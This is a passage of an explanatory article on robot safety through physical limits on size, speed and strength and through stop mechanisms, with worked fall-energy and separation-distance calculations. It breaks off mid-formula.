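# Physical design limits and stop mechanisms for robots: size, speed, strength, power cutoffs and the kill-switch problem

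## Why build a robot that people can outrun, overpower or switch off

Physical design limits restrict a robot's size, weight, speed, strength or energy supply. Stop mechanisms are the controls and circuits that halt it. Factory engineers have long used both to keep robots from injuring workers. Another reason for them is that a person should be able to escape or overpower a robot. This idea drew wide attention in August 2021, when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described a humanoid robot then called the Tesla Bot.

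Musk's slides listed the robot as 5 ft 8 in (1.73 m) tall and 125 lb (57 kg), with a top speed of 5 mph (8 km/h), the car site InsideEVs reported. He said Tesla was setting these values so that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it". The Drive, another car publication, quoted him as saying that for anyone who can run faster than 5 mph, "it'll be fine". The robot would carry up to 45 lb (20 kg) and deadlift up to 150 lb (68 kg), according to the technology magazine New Atlas. Tesla had no machine to show at the time, and Fortune (2021) described an actor in a body suit dancing on the stage instead.

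### From the Tesla Bot to Optimus

Journalists doubted some of these numbers from the start. The Drive called 125 lb ambitious for a battery-powered robot of that height. The Australian site CarsGuide remarked that a machine able to deadlift 68 kg is neither small nor weak, and added a "maybe" to Musk's assurance that people could overpower it. The doubts about weight were justified, at least for a while. TechSpot's *Tesla's AI Day delivers a real Optimus prototype and more FSD updates* reports that the prototype Tesla walked across a stage in 2022, the basis for the robot the company now calls Optimus, weighed 73 kg with a 2.3 kWh battery in its torso. That is 28% more than the weight given on the 2021 slide.

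Musk repeated the promise in a 2022 interview for the TED conference. According to Quartz, he added that the robot would contain a chip that nobody can update remotely and would deactivate at once on command. Teslarati, a site that follows Musk's companies, quoted him as describing a local ROM chip (read-only memory, whose contents are fixed at the factory) and giving "stop stop stop" as an example of a spoken command.

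Optimus has since reached early production. Tesla reported in its quarterly document of 21 October 2026 that the first production-quality robots were on the lines at Fremont, California, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, a French dossier on the company's official documents. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that, on that quarter's earnings call, Musk said deliveries to outside customers would come around the end of 2027 and that the hands, durability and AI were unfinished. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, he said he expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla has given neither a price nor a specific date for the first deliveries, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis,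 Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*.

The physical limits of Tesla's Optimus are harder to pin down than its schedule. Tesla Mag's dossier covers factories, chips and delivery dates but gives no weight, top speed or lifting limit. Other sources give conflicting figures for the third generation. MeteoWeb's *Robot, Tesla svela a Shanghai il nuovo Optimus che parla e lavora* (2026), an Italian report from a trade fair in March, describes a robot that is 173 cm tall, weighs 57 kg and walks at up to 12 km/h. Humanoid.Guide's online catalogue entry, *OPTIMUS GEN 3*, lists 180 cm, 52 kg and 10 km/h. MeteoWeb treats the Shanghai appearance as the official launch of the third generation, but Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) reports that images of the same generation surfaced in September, before any unveiling.

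Neither set of figures is very trustworthy, but both put the top speed above the 8 km/h given in 2021. MeteoWeb's figure would make the robot 50% faster than the one Musk told people they could run away from. As far as these reports show, the promise still rests on what he said in 2021 and 2022, and they mention no commitment to keep the production robot to the old numbers.

### Two different aims

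Physical limits can reduce the harm a robot does when it hits or falls on someone. They can also preserve people's ability to stop the machine, whether by reaching a switch, holding it back, or leaving and cutting the power from elsewhere. Low weight and low speed help with both aims, which is one reason discussions of robot safety treat them as one. Musk's 2021 remark was about a person's ability to stop or escape a robot that had gone wrong. A robot that meets that standard may still cause serious injuries, such as breaking a toddler's arm.

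Making a robot easy to stop is a separate aim from making it unable to injure people, as a large industrial arm shows. The arm is bolted to the factory floor, so anyone can outrun it by stepping beyond its reach. It draws its power through a cable, and a red button on the cell cuts that power. People's ability to stop it is about as secure as engineering can make it. Yet a single blow from the moving arm can kill, so factories put such machines behind fences. Designers could just as easily make the opposite mistake with a soft, light household robot that is too weak to bruise anyone. If its battery is sealed and its only off switch is a button in a phone app, nobody in the room has a proper way to turn it off when the network fails.

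The aims can also pull against each other inside one joint. A robot's electric motor usually drives the joint through gears. If the gear ratio is *N*, the joint turns at 1/*N* of the motor's speed, while its torque (turning force) is about *N* times the motor's, less what friction takes:

joint speed = motor speed / *N*

joint torque ≈ *N* × motor torque

Doubling a joint's gear ratio halves its top speed and nearly doubles its torque. Slowing a robot this way, with the same motor, makes it easier to outrun but harder to overpower. The slower limb does less damage in a passing knock, but it can squeeze harder if it traps a hand against a wall. To make a robot both slow and weak, the designer has to fit a smaller motor or limit the current, and accept that the robot will do less work.

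### Hazard, risk and the order of safety measures

In machine safety, a hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a heavy moving arm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Putting the arm behind a fence doesn't change the hazard, but it lowers the risk by making the arm less likely to strike anyone. A weaker motor lowers the risk by reducing the severity of the blow.

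ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety, requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order:

1. Inherently safe design, which means changing the machine itself so that the hazard disappears or shrinks. The standard's examples include limits on the driving force and on the mass and speed of moving parts.
2. Safeguards, such as fences, light curtains that detect a person, and other protective devices. Emergency stops belong to this step as a supplement.
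3. Information for the user: warnings, training, instructions.

A designer moves down the list only for the risk that remains after the step above. The order is practical because a property of the machine tends to stay effective for as long as the machine exists, but guards break or workers bypass them, and people do not always read instructions.

The same reasoning explains why a limit in hardware ranks above a limit in software. A software cap on walking speed works only if a sensor measures the speed, a processor compares it with the permitted value, and the motor drives respond to the command to slow down. A fault in any of these steps can defeat the cap, and so can a software update, whether well-meant or hostile. A hardware cap comes from the motor itself. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery, and this voltage grows with speed until too little current flows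 to push the motor any faster. The battery voltage, motor winding and gear ratio together set that maximum speed, and software cannot change them.

Hardware limits also have gaps. Some motor controllers can drive a motor past its normal top speed by weakening its magnetic field, which reduces torque, so designers who rely on that limit have to allow for this. A falling limb can also move faster than its motor could drive it. Software limits rank lower because more things have to work, but they are still useful. Engineers grade safety functions by the probability that they fail dangerously, and a well-built electronic speed monitor can earn a high grade.

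Musk's read-only chip falls between the two. It would prevent someone with network access from rewriting the stop command, but the other weaknesses of software would remain. A microphone and a speech recogniser would still have to pick up "stop stop stop" in what may be a noisy room, and the motors would still have to respond to the chip.

### Stops, and robots that can stand without power

Three terms for stopping a robot are easy to confuse. An emergency stop is a control, typically a red mushroom-shaped button, that a person uses to halt a machine when there is danger. It overrides other commands and stays engaged until someone resets it by hand. The robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for instance when a scanner detects a person too close, and the robot may resume once the person has left. "Kill switch" is the popular name for any device, on the robot or remote, that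 disables it entirely. The term has no settled engineering meaning, and in everyday speech it would include Musk's spoken command. Engineers also sort stops into categories by whether and when they cut power to the motors.

What happens after the power goes depends on the kind of robot:

- A fixed arm stays where it is. Brakes in its joints normally clamp shut when the current stops, so the arm holds its pose.
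- A wheeled mobile robot, such as a warehouse cart, rests on three or more wheels and remains upright, though a heavy one needs brakes to keep it from rolling on.
- A quadruped, the four-legged type often compared to a dog, can stand steadily on four feet, but its legs usually need motor torque to hold the body up. Without it the robot sinks or drops, from about knee height in the common models.
- A humanoid on two legs keeps its balance through constant small corrections by its motors. Take away the power and it falls over from its full height. Some robots with a human-shaped upper body avoid the problem by riding on a wheeled base.

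Engineers call a machine fail-safe when a fault or a loss of power puts it into its safe state. For the fixed arm and the cart, "off" is close enough to "safe" that a designer can build every stop around cutting the power. A walking humanoid is dynamically stable, meaning it needs active, powered control to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. It can also fall with the power on, as an Optimus did when it toppled backwards at a demonstration in Miami in December 2025, according to *Tesla Aktie*, an article on a German investors' site. Such a robot may fall on a person who overpowers it or hits its emergency stop from arm's length.

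### The argument over whether limits are worth having

The argument for physical limits is that they cap the harm a robot can do when its software fails, even though they do not make it behave well. Engineers can test an AI-driven robot's learned programs in many situations but cannot predict what they will do in all of them. Motors that are too weak to break a bone remain too weak after a programming error, a bad update or a hack. Someone can also check the limits with a scale, a stopwatch and a force gauge, without understanding the program.

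Critics of this approach object that a robot needs a minimum speed and strength to do the work people buy it for. Lambert reported that Tesla expects its first outside customers to use Optimus for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. A robot that cannot lift the parts is useless in such a job, but the torque that lifts 68 kg off the floor is also available in a struggle with a person. Softness also makes durability harder to achieve. On the October call, Musk explained that the robot's fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and that, unlike human skin, they do not heal. He called the hand the main hardware problem.

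Another objection is that physical limits address too little of the danger. After Tesla's 2022 presentation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that humanoids in the home can't be expected to be safe until their software has common sense. A slow, weak robot can still leave a pan on a lit stove or hand someone the wrong medicine. This is a good reason not to rely on limits alone, but they are still useful because a robot without common sense does less damage if it is light and slow.

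The drawbacks of these limits depend on where the robot works. A factory can fence off a strong machine, so it has less need for a weak one. A kitchen has no room for a fence, and the people nearby may include a child or someone who cannot run. A general-purpose humanoid is supposed to work in both places with one body, so if the factory jobs determine its strength, the household gets the same motors. The manufacturer could limit the home version's strength in software, but that limit would depend on the same code that a physical limit is meant to back up.

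## Size and mass: how danger grows with scale

A smaller robot does less harm when it falls, and the harm shrinks faster than the robot's height. If two robots have the same proportions and materials and one is half as tall, the shorter one has an eighth of the mass and releases a sixteenth of the energy when it topples.

### The energy of a fall

Suppose a designer multiplies every length in a robot by a factor *s*. The volume grows by *s*³, and so does the mass if the materials stay the same. A taller robot also has further to fall. The energy that gravity releases equals the mass *m*, times the acceleration of gravity *g* (9.81 m/s²), times the distance by which the centre of mass drops. If the centre of mass of a robot of height *L* lies halfway up, toppling from upright to flat on the floor releases about

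fall energy = *m* × *g* × *L*/2

The mass contributes *s*³ and the height another *s*, so the energy grows with the fourth power of height.

A robot 1.75 m tall and weighing 80 kg is about the size of an adult man. If it falls over, its centre of mass drops 0.875 m and the fall releases 80 × 9.81 × 0.875 ≈ 690 joules (J), as much as a 70 kg weight falling one metre. A half-height copy weighs 10 kg and releases 10 × 9.81 × 0.4375 ≈ 43 J, as much as a 4.4 kg weight falling the same distance.

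The speed of the head follows from the same energy. A robot that topples stiffly behaves much like a uniform rod pivoting at the floor, whose moment of inertia (its resistance to being spun) is *mL*²/3. If all the released energy goes into rotation at an angular speed ω, then

*mgL*/2 = ½ × (*mL*²/3) × ω²

ω = √(3*g*/*L*)

head speed = ω × *L* = √(3*gL*)

This gives about 7 m/s (26 km/h) for the 1.75 m robot and about 5 m/s for the half-height copy. The taller robot's head lands faster than a stone dropped from the same height (5.9 m/s) because the rest of the falling body drives it down.

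Mass cancels out of the last formula, so a light robot's head comes down as fast as that of a heavy robot of the same height, though with less energy. Reducing the height lowers both the speed and the energy.

These figures assume a stiff body that pivots at its feet. A real robot may buckle at the knees or fold itself up as it falls, and a person underneath absorbs only part of the energy because the floor and the robot's frame absorb the rest. But the robot's motors can also add energy to the fall.

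### Brooks's case against full-size walking robots

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks applies a scaling argument to walking humanoids. Companies promise humanoids that fit into spaces made for people, so the robots have to be full-sized and safe at a distance of centimetres. In home care, people would lean on them. Brooks says he has felt safe standing beside half-size humanoids, and that visitors who do the same assume a larger version will soon follow. He answers that a robot 50% larger in every direction needs about 3.4 times the energy, and one twice as large needs 8 times.

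Brooks's factor for doubling a robot's size is 8, while the fall calculation gives 16. He derives it a little loosely from force equals mass times acceleration, which gives force rather than energy. The factor is still right if both robots' limbs move at the same speed, because kinetic energy is then proportional to mass, but it is too low for robots that fall through their own height. Brooks expects more than 8 for a different reason. A leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only with *s*², so the larger robot needs disproportionately thick and heavy legs.

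He also explains that the motors' extra energy comes from how humanoids keep their balance. People walk on springy tendons that store energy in one step and return it in the next. Current humanoids are stiff, and when they start to lose balance, their motors pump in a burst of energy, which the legs normally get rid of by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, the legs still carry that energy but have nothing to push against, so they whip through the air and hit whatever is in their path. This energy adds to the 690 J from gravity.

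Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. He cites no measurement for this distance, but the geometry supports it. A 1.75 m robot that falls over lands within 1.75 m of its feet, an outstretched arm adds perhaps half a metre, and the rest allows for a stumbling step. He notes that even the companies' videos do not show people near a walking humanoid unless a big table stands between them. He expects no humanoids to be certified for use in areas shared with people until someone invents a much safer way of walking.

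In a comment below the essay, someone writing as one of the makers of Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, disputed part of this. The commenter argued that motors under software control can now imitate springs, and that humanoids can work in separate cells until a version that is safe around people arrives, under a 24-month plan. In a comment that is evidently his, Brooks recalls that he was standing far too close to a Digit when it fell some years ago, and says he has stayed away from walking ones since.

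The scaling argument assumes that the larger robot is an enlarged copy of the smaller one, but a manufacturer can build a tall robot with less material than such a copy would have.

### Light robots on sale

The home humanoid NEO, for example, stands 5 ft 6 in (168 cm) and weighs 66 lb (30 kg), according to 1X's *NEO* page. *Fauna Sprout* (Fauna Robotics Team, 2026) describes Sprout, a child-sized humanoid for developers that is 107 cm tall and weighs 22.7 kg. A copy of Sprout enlarged to NEO's height would weigh about 87 kg, nearly three times as much as NEO. 1X attributes NEO's low weight to having fewer components. Tendons move the robot's joints, and a soft polymer lattice covers its hardware.

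By the formula above, NEO would still release about 250 J in a fall from standing, and its head would hit the ground at about 7 m/s. That energy is little more than a third of the 80 kg robot's but twice Sprout's. 1X also claims a Head Injury Criterion (a crash-test score for blows to the head) below 250, but doesn't say what kind of impact this covers.

The table compares these robots with three other light machines and the 80 kg robot from the example. One of the three is the R1, a humanoid that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells from $4,900. The other two are made by the American company Hello Robot and have a telescoping arm on a wheeled base; their figures are from Hello Robot's *Stretch 3* and *Meet Stretch 4*. The fall energies are calculated for a centre of mass at mid-height, so the table omits them for the wheeled robots, whose weight is mostly near the floor.

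| Robot | Stands on | Height | Mass | Payload, as the maker gives it | Fall energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example robot | two legs | 175 cm | 80 kg | – | 690 J |
| 1X NEO | two legs | 168 cm | 30 kg | arm 8 kg; carries 25 kg | 250 J |
| Unitree R1 | two legs | 123 cm | 27–29 kg | arm about 2 kg | 160–175 J |
| Fauna Sprout | two legs | 107 cm | 22.7 kg | arm raised forward: 3.7 kg for under 10 s, 0.7 kg indefinitely | 120 J |
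| Hello Robot Stretch 3 | wheels | 141 cm | 24.5 kg | 2 kg | – |
| Hello Robot Stretch 4 | wheels | 160 cm | 46 kg | 2.5 kg arm out, 4 kg arm in | – |

The payloads are hard to compare because the makers measure them differently. Sprout's arm can hold 11.2 kg for a few seconds with the elbow bent, but only 1.1 kg in that position indefinitely. 1X gives a figure of 8 kg for NEO but doesn't state how long it can hold that weight.

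The makers differ on how close people can safely get to their robots. The Fauna team says Sprout's light, soft build makes it safe to operate close to people, and Hello Robot advertises that Stretch 4 can work safely "shoulder to shoulder with people". But Unitree tells R1 owners to keep a sufficient safety distance at all times and warns of the robot's "immense power output".

Mass also matters in a struggle. A standing robot can push sideways only as hard as the friction under its feet allows, and the maximum friction is proportional to its weight. With rubber soles on a dry floor (a friction coefficient of about 0.6), an 80 kg robot can push with at most about 470 newtons (N). A 30 kg robot can manage about 180 N, and the 10 kg half-height copy about 60 N, roughly the force needed to lift a 6 kg bag. A person can therefore shove a light robot aside even if its motors are strong. This limit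 doesn't hold if the robot braces a foot against a wall, and it doesn't affect how hard the robot's hand can squeeze a wrist.

### What a small or light body gives up

A kitchen worktop is about 90 cm high, so Sprout's head rises only 17 cm above it, and the wall cupboards are out of reach. The Fauna team accept that Sprout's height limits it in some environments, but they argue that being short lowers the energy of falls and accidental contact, and they cite Brooks's essay.

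Payload suffers as well, partly because a robot's own mass is its counterweight. When it holds something in front of its feet, it tips forward once the load's leverage about the toes exceeds that of its body. If the centre of mass lies a distance *d* behind the toes and the load hangs a distance *r* in front of them, then

greatest load = robot mass × *d*/*r*

With *d* at 12 cm and *r* at 48 cm, a 30 kg robot can hold at most 7.5 kg and an 80 kg robot 20 kg, however strong their arms are. Leaning back raises both limits. 1X also lists a lift of 154 lb (70 kg) for NEO, over twice the robot's own mass, which it could manage only with the load almost directly above its feet.

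Small arms have small motors, which overheat under a steady load. Fauna recommends against holding Sprout's arms out sideways indefinitely, even when they carry nothing. When Unitree announced the R1, CNX Software's *$5,900 Unitree R1 is an ultra-lightweight, customizable humanoid robot* (2025) ruled it out as a robotic maid because it lacked dexterous hands and had limited torque.

Battery space shrinks with the cube of height. A smaller body needs less energy to walk, but its computer and cameras draw about as much power as they would in a large one. The R1 runs for about an hour. Sprout runs for 3 to 3.5 hours on packs of about 234 or 468 watt-hours, and NEO runs for 4 hours on an 842 watt-hour battery.

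Stairs are harder for robots with short legs. The R1's thigh and calf together measure 60 cm, so an 18 cm step is 30% of its leg length, compared with about 20% for most adults.

Hello Robot's Stretch shows these compromises across several versions. When the first one came out in 2020, IEEE Entrepreneurship described it as trading functionality for small size and low cost. Its designers saved weight by letting the base do some of the arm's work. The arm extends at right angles to the direction of travel, so the robot moves its gripper along a shelf or table by driving forwards or backwards. The latest version, Stretch 4, is 13% taller than Stretch 3 and 88% heavier. Scaling up the old design to the same height would have added only 46% to its mass.

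*Hello Robot's latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger* (Wessling, 2026) explains why the robot grew. The company builds for people with severe mobility impairments, many of whom sit in powered wheelchairs with their heads too high for a short robot to serve. Co-founder Charlie Kemp said the team would have preferred to keep the robot shorter and lighter. Chief executive Aaron Edsinger said safety becomes a bigger concern as a robot gets "bigger, stronger, and faster". He still wants an owner to be able to press the stop button, push the robot aside and put it in a closet. The company made the 13.6 kg battery pack removable to keep the robot portable.

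Hello Robot's *Robot Safety Guide* calls for two people to lift the Stretch RE1, the lightest version of the robot at 23 kg, though one person can stop it, tilt it and roll it away.

### Threehalves: too big for the door

A robot can be too large to enter some places, and Satyress, a start-up in California, has adopted this as a safety measure. The company is designing Threehalves, a remote-controlled machine with four legs, a human-like torso and a horned head, to do forestry and disaster work with tools such as chainsaws. It is just under 7 ft (2.1 m) tall and weighs 240 lb (109 kg), a company representative said in The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top*.

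Accounts differ on whether the robot's horns stop it from passing through standard doors. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers "superpowers" for dangerous jobs* reports that they do, and that the robot cannot turn around in a standard hallway. According to The Debrief, the standard horns only slow it down in a doorway, and a larger set makes passage impossible. Yanko Design's *A Goat-Headed Robot With a Chainsaw Is Actually a Great Idea* supports The Debrief's account, citing Satyress's website.

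This helps people get away from the robot but does not soften a blow. People can take refuge in a building, but Satyress wants to use the robot in the forest, where there are no doors to keep it out. The horns are also a weaker limit than a wide torso would be, since an owner who can swap them for larger ones can presumably remove them. The representative said the horns signal that the robot is not a security guard, but founder Beau Gaston told a podcast cited by Dezeen that police forces have asked about using it.

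Threehalves also has an unusual stop mechanism. Air reservoirs in its chest and back hold pressure, and if the pressure escapes, pins lock all the joints. Parking brakes on heavy lorries work similarly, with air pressure holding them off so that a leak applies them. The design is fail-safe in theory, and because the robot has four legs, it should stay standing when the joints lock. Company images show someone puncturing the reservoirs with a knife or a gun. The representative explained that no control system can be guaranteed against faults, and that puncturing a reservoir would let a bystander lock the joints from a distance without necessarily ruining the robot. The robot also has an ordinary emergency stop button on its stomach, but pressing it requires standing within reach of the chainsaw.

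As of August 2026, Threehalves was not yet a functioning robot, and none of this had been shown to work. The company told The Debrief that it was still testing components and that a commercial version was more than two years away. In FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves*, Gaston called it "my half-built robot" and said that he and one colleague, working on it as a side project, were still developing the lower half.

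### Heavy wheels against light legs

A heavy robot on a low wheeled base can be safer than a light one on two legs, because it is much less likely to fall. A standing object tips over when its centre of mass passes beyond the edge of its base. If the edge is a horizontal distance *b* from the centre and the centre of mass is at height *h*, this happens at a tilt of arctan(*b*/*h*). Stretch 4's base is 45 cm across, so *b* is at most 22.5 cm. If its centre of mass were 30 cm above the floor, a plausible assumption, the robot could tilt about 37 degrees before tipping over. If its centre of mass were at mid-height, it would tip at 16 degrees. Adding mass low in the base, such as a battery, therefore makes the robot more stable.

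The remaining danger is the energy of driving into someone, ½ × mass × speed². At 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, the 46 kg Stretch 4 carries 23 J, less than a tenth of what the lighter NEO would release by toppling. A wheeled robot at that speed would have to weigh about half a tonne to carry as much energy as NEO's fall releases. A wheeled robot also stays upright when its battery dies, and the comment attributed to Brooks calls wheeled robots inherently safer than "something that can fall on you just through loss of power".

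A wheeled robot can still fall. Hello Robot warns in its safety guide for the Stretch RE1 that the robot can topple onto a person if it hits a bump at speed, pushes hard with its arm raised, or drives off a stair. Its sensors detect a drop but don't stop the base, so the company tells users to keep the robot at least 3 metres from stairs. A house with several floors needs one robot per floor, or someone to carry it between floors. Edsinger said that safety certification was still to come even for Stretch 4.

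The advantage also disappears if the base is heavy and fast enough. Boston Dynamics sells an unrelated warehouse robot that is also called Stretch. The company's *Stretch case pick brochure* (2026) lists a mass of 1,500 kg, a maximum box weight of 23 kg and a top driving speed of 2 m/s. At that speed the robot carries 3,000 J, more than four times the energy of the 80 kg humanoid's fall, and nobody could push it off a person it had pinned against a wall. At 0.5 m/s it would carry about 190 J.

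## Speed: outrunning a robot and stopping it in time

A robot moving at 5 mph (2.24 m/s), the top speed on Musk's 2021 slide, is faster than people normally walk but slower than a fit adult runs. To escape it on foot, a person has to run, and needs a head start and somewhere to go. Many people cannot run, and most rooms are too small for running to help.

### Who can outrun 5 mph

Measured walking speeds fall well short of 2.24 m/s. The 379 people aged 21 to 80 in *Reference Values for Habitual and Fast Gait Speed in Singapore Adults* had a median speed of 1.08 m/s at their usual pace and 1.55 m/s when they walked fast. The 54 healthy older adults in *Detailed spatial characterization of superficial hip muscle activation during walking* averaged 1.74 m/s at a fast walk. They were probably fitter than most people their age, since the 11,945 older Colombians in *Percentile model and usual gait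 speed reference values in Colombian older adults* averaged 0.79 m/s at their usual pace. *Asian Reference Values for Handgrip Strength, Gait Speed* gives a median of 0.52 m/s for women aged 85 to 94, timed over 2.5 m. *A Social Force Model of the Evacuation from a Big Box Store* (2026) uses averages of 0.94 m/s for people on crutches and 0.79 m/s for people in wheelchairs.

Suppose a robot moving at 2.24 m/s starts 3 m (the distance Brooks recommends keeping) behind each of these people, who are already moving away from it. The time the robot takes to catch up is 3 m divided by the difference between the two speeds.

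| Person | Speed | Robot catches up after | Person has covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 85–94, usual walk | 0.52 m/s | 1.7 s | 0.9 m |
| Wheelchair user | 0.79 m/s | 2.1 s | 1.6 m |
| Person on crutches | 0.94 m/s | 2.3 s | 2.2 m |
| Singapore adult, usual walk | 1.08 m/s | 2.6 s | 2.8 m |
| Singapore adult, fast walk | 1.55 m/s | 4.3 s | 6.7 m |
| Healthy older adult, fast walk | 1.74 m/s | 6.0 s | 10.4 m |

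A healthy adult can outrun the robot over a short distance, since its speed of 2.24 m/s is a slow jog, about seven and a half minutes per kilometre. The record holders aged 70 to 74 in *Aging induces a step-like change in the motor ability structure of athletes* averaged 6.78 m/s over 100 m, three times the robot's speed, but they are a poor guide to ordinary pensioners. Musk's assurance is of little use to most American adults who have serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs, about 12.1% of the adult population according to an official figure cited in *Measuring spatial accessibility for wheelchair users*.

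Even a good runner needs time to react and accelerate. Someone who takes a second to react to a robot moving at 2.24 m/s, then accelerates at 2 m/s², loses 2.24 m while reacting and another 1.25 m before matching its speed. The total is about 3.5 m, so a robot that started 3 m away at full speed would reach them before then. It would cross a 5 m living room in 2.2 seconds. These figures slightly understate the person's chances, because a person can sidestep or get behind a table, and a robot starting from rest also has to accelerate.

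A person has more room to run outdoors, but the robot doesn't tire. Someone who runs at 4 m/s for 30 seconds gains 53 m on it. If they then slow to a 1.4 m/s walk, the robot catches up in about a minute. Running helps if the person reaches a door that locks or a switch that cuts the robot's power.

Humanoids can also now run much faster than five miles an hour. Mint's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* reports that a Tiangong Ultra, made by the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, ran 100 m in 8.64 seconds in August 2026, averaging 11.6 m/s and beating Usain Bolt's human record by almost a second. Several runners, including the winner, ended their races by crashing into a padded barrier. A slightly slower record run the day before had also ended at the barrier. After that earlier run, the roboticist Dennis Hong told ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets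 A New 100-Metre Sprint Record At Beijing Games* (2026) that the harder question is whether such robots can move and stop safely.

Friction limits how hard a robot can brake, so its braking distance is at least speed² / (2 × friction coefficient × *g*). With the friction coefficient of 0.6 used earlier for rubber soles, a robot needs at least 0.4 m to stop from 2.24 m/s and more than 11 m to stop from 11.6 m/s. A two-legged robot would probably pitch forward if it braked this hard, so the real distances are longer.

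### Energy, and limbs that outpace the body

Kinetic energy and braking distance both grow with the square of speed. A 57 kg robot carries about 142 J at 5 mph. At 12 km/h, the speed MeteoWeb gave for the latest Optimus, the same mass carries about 317 J, so 50% more speed more than doubles the energy. Unitree's H1 weighs around 62 kg and briefly reached 10.1 m/s on a running track, according to heise's *Unitree's humanoid H1 robot reaches 10.1 m/s in the 100m sprint*, though Unitree allows for measurement error. At that speed it would carry nearly 3,200 J, slightly more than the 1,500 kg warehouse robot Stretch carries at full speed.

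A slow walking robot still has potential energy from its height. The Tesla Bot on the 2021 slide would release about 480 J by toppling over, more than three times its kinetic energy at 5 mph. Slowing it further would make it easier to escape from but would do little to reduce the energy of a fall.

The top speed in a specification normally describes the whole body, and the limbs move faster. If each foot stands still for half of every stride, it has to average twice the body's speed during the other half, or about 4.5 m/s for a robot travelling at 2.24 m/s. Even when the robot stands still, a straight 0.6 m arm swinging from the shoulder at 6 radians per second (almost one turn per second) moves its hand at 3.6 m/s. A person who could easily outrun this robot has no time to dodge its hand, so a useful speed limit has to cover the limbs as well. Force limits govern how hard the hand may hit.

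### Speed and separation monitoring

Factories instead use speed and separation monitoring, so people don't have to outrun the robot. Sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops early enough to be at rest before it can touch anyone. The rules come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates part of that specification.

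The smallest safe distance is the sum of everything that shortens the gap before the robot has stopped:

separation = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

- The person keeps walking towards the robot during both its reaction and its braking. If the system does not measure their speed, it assumes 1.6 m/s.
- The robot keeps moving at its old speed during the reaction time. Hoffmann (2024), in *Humanoid robots*, a set of university lecture slides, counts in this the time to detect the person, process the signal and trigger the stop.
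- The braking distance is what the robot covers from the stop command until it is still. Hoffmann notes that braking time is not a constant. It varies with the robot's pose, speed, tool and load, so a designer has to measure the bad cases.
- One allowance covers how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before the sensor registers it. Others cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

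Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s towards a person who walks at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake evenly to a stop. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.1 m before it brakes and ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m while braking. Adding 0.3 m for allowances brings the total to about 1.2 m.

At twice the speed and the same deceleration, the robot takes 0.6 s to brake and needs four times the braking distance. The person also has more time to approach, and the total distance rises to about 2.2 m. The table adds two slower speeds and the time the robot would need to move a part 1.2 m if it accelerated as hard as it brakes.

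| Robot speed | Person's approach | Robot's travel while reacting | Braking distance | Allowances | Separation | Time for a 1.2 m move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.30 m | 0.6 m | 4.9 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.30 m | 0.8 m | 2.6 s |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 1.2 m | 1.5 s |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.30 m | 2.2 m | 1.2 s |

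In every row except the slowest, the distance the person covers is the largest term, so a quicker reaction and harder braking reduce the total by more than they reduce the robot's travel. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) also gives about 0.8 m for a small arm, the UR3, running at 0.5 m/s.

Optimistic inputs can make the separation distance look much smaller. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m for a larger arm, the UR10e, at 5 m/s, before adding the reach allowance and the error in the person's position. The calculation assumes a 4-millisecond reaction time, a 100-millisecond braking time and a 50 mm braking distance. But an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 250 mm, and correcting that figure alone nearly doubles the separation distance.

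### What the distance costs

The separation distance takes up floor space. Hoffmann describes a case in which the formula gave 1.17 m, but the system measured from the robot's base and did not track the moving arm, so he had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 m, for a total of 1.97 m. A circle of that radius covers about 12 m², while the arm can reach only 2 m². With the 2.2 m separation from the faster example, the same arm would need almost 29 m².

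Slowing the robot also reduces output, but not in proportion to the speed. Halving the speed from 2 m/s to 1 m/s makes the 1.2 m move take only a quarter longer, because at 2 m/s the robot spends the whole move speeding up or slowing down. At 0.25 m/s, the move takes four times as long as at 2 m/s. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, users typically set a fixed speed based on the worst possible collision at a workplace, which slows the robot even when nobody is near.

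One remedy is to divide the floor into zones. In the version described in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot works at full speed while people are in the outer zone, slows when someone enters the middle one, and stops when they enter the inner one. The limit can also vary continuously, as in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), which treats the separation rule as a limit on speed. Let *S* be the current distance, *C* the allowances, *w* the person's speed, *T* the reaction time and *a* the robot's deceleration. Solving the separation formula for the robot's speed *v* gives

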